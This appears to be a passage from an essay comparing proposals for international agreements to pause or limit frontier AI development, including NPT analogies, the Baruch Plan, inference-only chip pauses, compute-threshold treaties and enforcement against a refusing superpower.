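The NPT is the best model for this purpose because Washington and Beijing could both want it and neither would have to slow down. But part of what the strategy would protect is already free to download, and the rest may not stay secret for long. Hatz reports a study by Toby Ord of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated. He concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

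To restrain the leading powers themselves, the paper relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. This needs no treaty, but it works only if each side can recognise such a bid in time and sabotage it without starting a war. The record of attacks on nuclear plants is not encouraging, since Iraq came closer to a bomb after Israel destroyed its reactor.

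### The leaders as the source of danger

The NPT was meant to keep more countries from getting the bomb, and it could do that while leaving thousands of existing warheads in place. Many of the people most worried about AI fear the first developer to build superintelligence more than the tenth. Aaron Scher of MIRI argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that such a system would threaten people everywhere, wherever it was built. If he is right, a treaty modelled on the NPT would exempt the parties most likely to cause the disaster.

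An American order from June 2026 shows how restrictions on followers work in practice. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting access to the model from abroad and by foreign nationals in the United States. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the model was offline by the end of the week, apparently because of concern that users could get round its safeguards. The government could evidently act against a leading developer within days. But judging by the published details, the letter restricted who could use the model and did not stop Anthropic from training a stronger one.

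The best reply is that holding back followers lets the leaders slow down. A developer three years ahead can pause for a year and keep its lead, while one six months ahead cannot. Amodei's plan relies on this, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports his view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. A longer lead does make a pause possible, but a government can also use it to go faster, and the NPT pattern does not oblige it to slow down. Nuclear history suggests that leaders would keep building, since the Soviet Union went on adding warheads for 18 years after it signed the NPT.

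### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments considered controls that would have bound even the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a State Department committee, proposed that an international body control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations for the American government. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons to come first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

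Zaidi and Dafoe studied the plan in 2021 for its lessons about AI. In Hatz's summary, they blame its failure on growing hostility between the superpowers, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and political manoeuvring in Washington. They think secrecy can harm AI policy too, because officials who cannot discuss a technology openly make worse decisions about it and give rivals less reason to trust them. They also find that, between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led people to seriously consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

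The balance of power today is less lopsided than in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The best Chinese models are about half a year behind the American ones, so a halt now would leave both countries with powerful AI. But it would also preserve an American lead in chips and computing capacity, and Beijing might object to that as Moscow did in 1946.

The dispute over who goes first would also return. The United States would probably want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it made any concessions, while China would probably want relief from the chip controls before it let the inspectors in.

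### Chips that can only run existing models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to the magazine Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models. Owners would register their old chips, show that they were not using them for training, and phase them out as the new ones arrived.

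Inference-only chips are possible because only training requires a chip to update the weights, and a chip can be designed to make that step impractically slow. In the most extreme design, the manufacturer builds the weights of one approved model into the circuits, where nobody can alter them. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen note in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that model-specific chips already exist but sell poorly because better models keep replacing the ones they run. That drawback would matter much less during a pause.

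Scher and Thiergart had already rated the idea's feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years of work. They warned that owners could probably convert some current inference chips to training easily, so designers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at training. Until those chips were widely available, the pause would depend on proving that ordinary chips were not being used for training, and Fithian concedes that the tools for this are still in development. As a domestic stopgap, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

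The hardwired pause prevents the capacity for secret training from growing, as it can during other pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040 but continue to build data centres. If each country's stock of chips doubled every year, a secret 5% of it would be 32 times as powerful at the end of the pause as at the beginning. A country that cheated could then finish in one month a training run that would have taken 32 months at the start. If all the new chips can only run existing models, the capacity for secret training shrinks instead.

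A pause would not solve the problem of better algorithms, which reduce the number of chips a training run needs. Fithian says that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If going well beyond it would take 300,000 chips for a year, and algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, the same run would need about five chips by the end of a ten-year pause. For the run to still need 30,000 chips by then, efficiency could improve by only about 26% a year. The pause itself would slow progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas in large runs, but the AI models still running could help them find new ones. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that the pace of algorithmic progress affects how long a pause could last.

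The plan is fairer than the NPT, since its ban on training applies to the United States as much as to Kenya, and everyone may buy inference chips. Countries could also share "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared work. The companies whose models were already approved would clearly benefit most, because no newcomer could compete with them for a decade. To address this danger, the plan calls for regulation to stop those companies from exploiting their position.

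Their case for joining and staying in rests on the idea of a repeated game, in which each side behaves well today because it wants the other to behave well tomorrow. Suppose the pause is worth b a year to a government that values each year's benefit at d times the previous year's. If it cheats and the pause collapses from next year on, it loses

b × d / (1 − d)

A patient government with d = 0.9 loses nine years' worth of benefits, while one that thinks mostly about the next election, with d = 0.5, loses only one. The paper acknowledges that policymakers in both countries may lack patience. A more basic difficulty is that the calculation assumes the game continues. A government that expected secret superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rival would not worry about the rival's response.

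### Treaties that cap or prohibit training

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. Other proposals set far higher thresholds. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a ban above 10^27 FLOP and a register of American runs above 10^25.

| Training run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| MIRI: monitoring starts | 10^22 |
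| MIRI: ban starts | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Epoch AI's estimate) | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| *Keep the Future Human*: registration starts | 10^25 |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human*: ban starts | 10^27 |

The higher line would have allowed GPT-5, and DeepSeek could have trained V4 Pro without registering it. MIRI's lower line would forbid anyone to repeat either run, although people could keep using current AI applications that are safe. A low line leaves a margin in case algorithms improve. The forum post *AI breakout time* also favours a low line because today's models speed up the development of their successors. The closer to danger the parties stop, the less time a cheat needs to reach it. The post therefore proposes choosing the threshold by this breakout time, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran agreement did.

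A low compute threshold also requires monitoring small clusters. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the treaty would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. But five such clusters, linked over the internet without losing speed, would reach 10^24 in a year, and about 500 would reach 10^26 in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable?*, treat finding hidden computing capacity as the problem that decides whether enforcement works, and look for the size of training run at which each detection method fails.

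Scher and colleagues would accept these burdens because, they argue, humanity could probably survive the other risks from AI but might not survive an AI capable of permanently taking power from humans. They see a halt as the only acceptable protection. A government that shared this belief would have ample reason to join, but one that doubted it would see a treaty that stops its best companies from improving their products and gives foreign inspectors a list of its chips. Smaller countries would face the same limits as the great powers, which is fairer than the NPT, but the United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces those limits.

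Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, wants superintelligence banned outright. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he called on the United States to ban its development at home and seek an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". He thinks governments must act soon, because within a few years better algorithms and chips could make the projects needed to build superintelligence too small to monitor.

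A prohibition treats all countries alike, so it has more in common with the bans on chemical and biological weapons than with the NPT. However, it is hard to define what should be prohibited. Miotti describes superintelligence as vastly more capable than humans and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Inspectors could confirm that a model fitted this description only when it was too late, so a workable ban would need to limit something they can measure earlier, such as compute. Such a limit would have the same problems as MIRI's draft.

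Some critics think great-power rivalry rules out an agreement. Miotti answers that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weak evidence for a treaty, because the first 25 of those years came before the NPT was in force, and the states that could have used the weapons were mostly ones the treaty allowed to keep them. He has better evidence for his claim that support is broader than it looks. In autumn 2025 Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both called for a prohibition.

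### If one power refuses

The NPT has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and remain outside it. A comparable exception would defeat a treaty to prevent superintelligence if a single project anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Miotti would answer a refusal with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. These could work against a small country that needs foreign chips. They look much weaker against China, which has stayed about six months behind the frontier through four years of chip controls. Nobody has seriously tried them against the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle withhold lithography machines and chips from American companies, but both depend on the United States for their security.

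The hardwired pause proposal covers only the case in which Washington and Beijing both want to stop, provided each can verify that the other has. Fithian thinks that outsiders could slow a superpower that refused, but that imposing a pause on it would be far harder than agreeing on one. Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a time to interest China. *Keep the Future Human* takes a similar approach, in which the American government would ask companies to stop any run above the limit, urge other countries to follow, and warn that it might lift the pause if they did not. This avoids the Baruch Plan's quarrel over who goes first, because the leader moves first and risks only the time it spends waiting. That risk would be small for a country three years ahead and fairly large for a country six months ahead.

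Amodei would ask for less, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing of models before release, and then a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors. He argues that a country gives up little of its strategic advantage by slowing from an extreme pace to a merely fast one. He also calls the harder forms of global agreement unlikely. *Who Can Say No?* replies that in 1987 the superpowers let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

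A speed limit would be easier to accept than a halt, because a country that discovered the other cheating would have fallen less far behind. But it would be harder to check. Any large training run would violate a halt, whereas a speed limit would let both countries keep training, so inspectors would have to judge how much of the research the AI is doing. AI Frontiers proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies for this kind of inspection, with permission to read staff messages, work logs and code.
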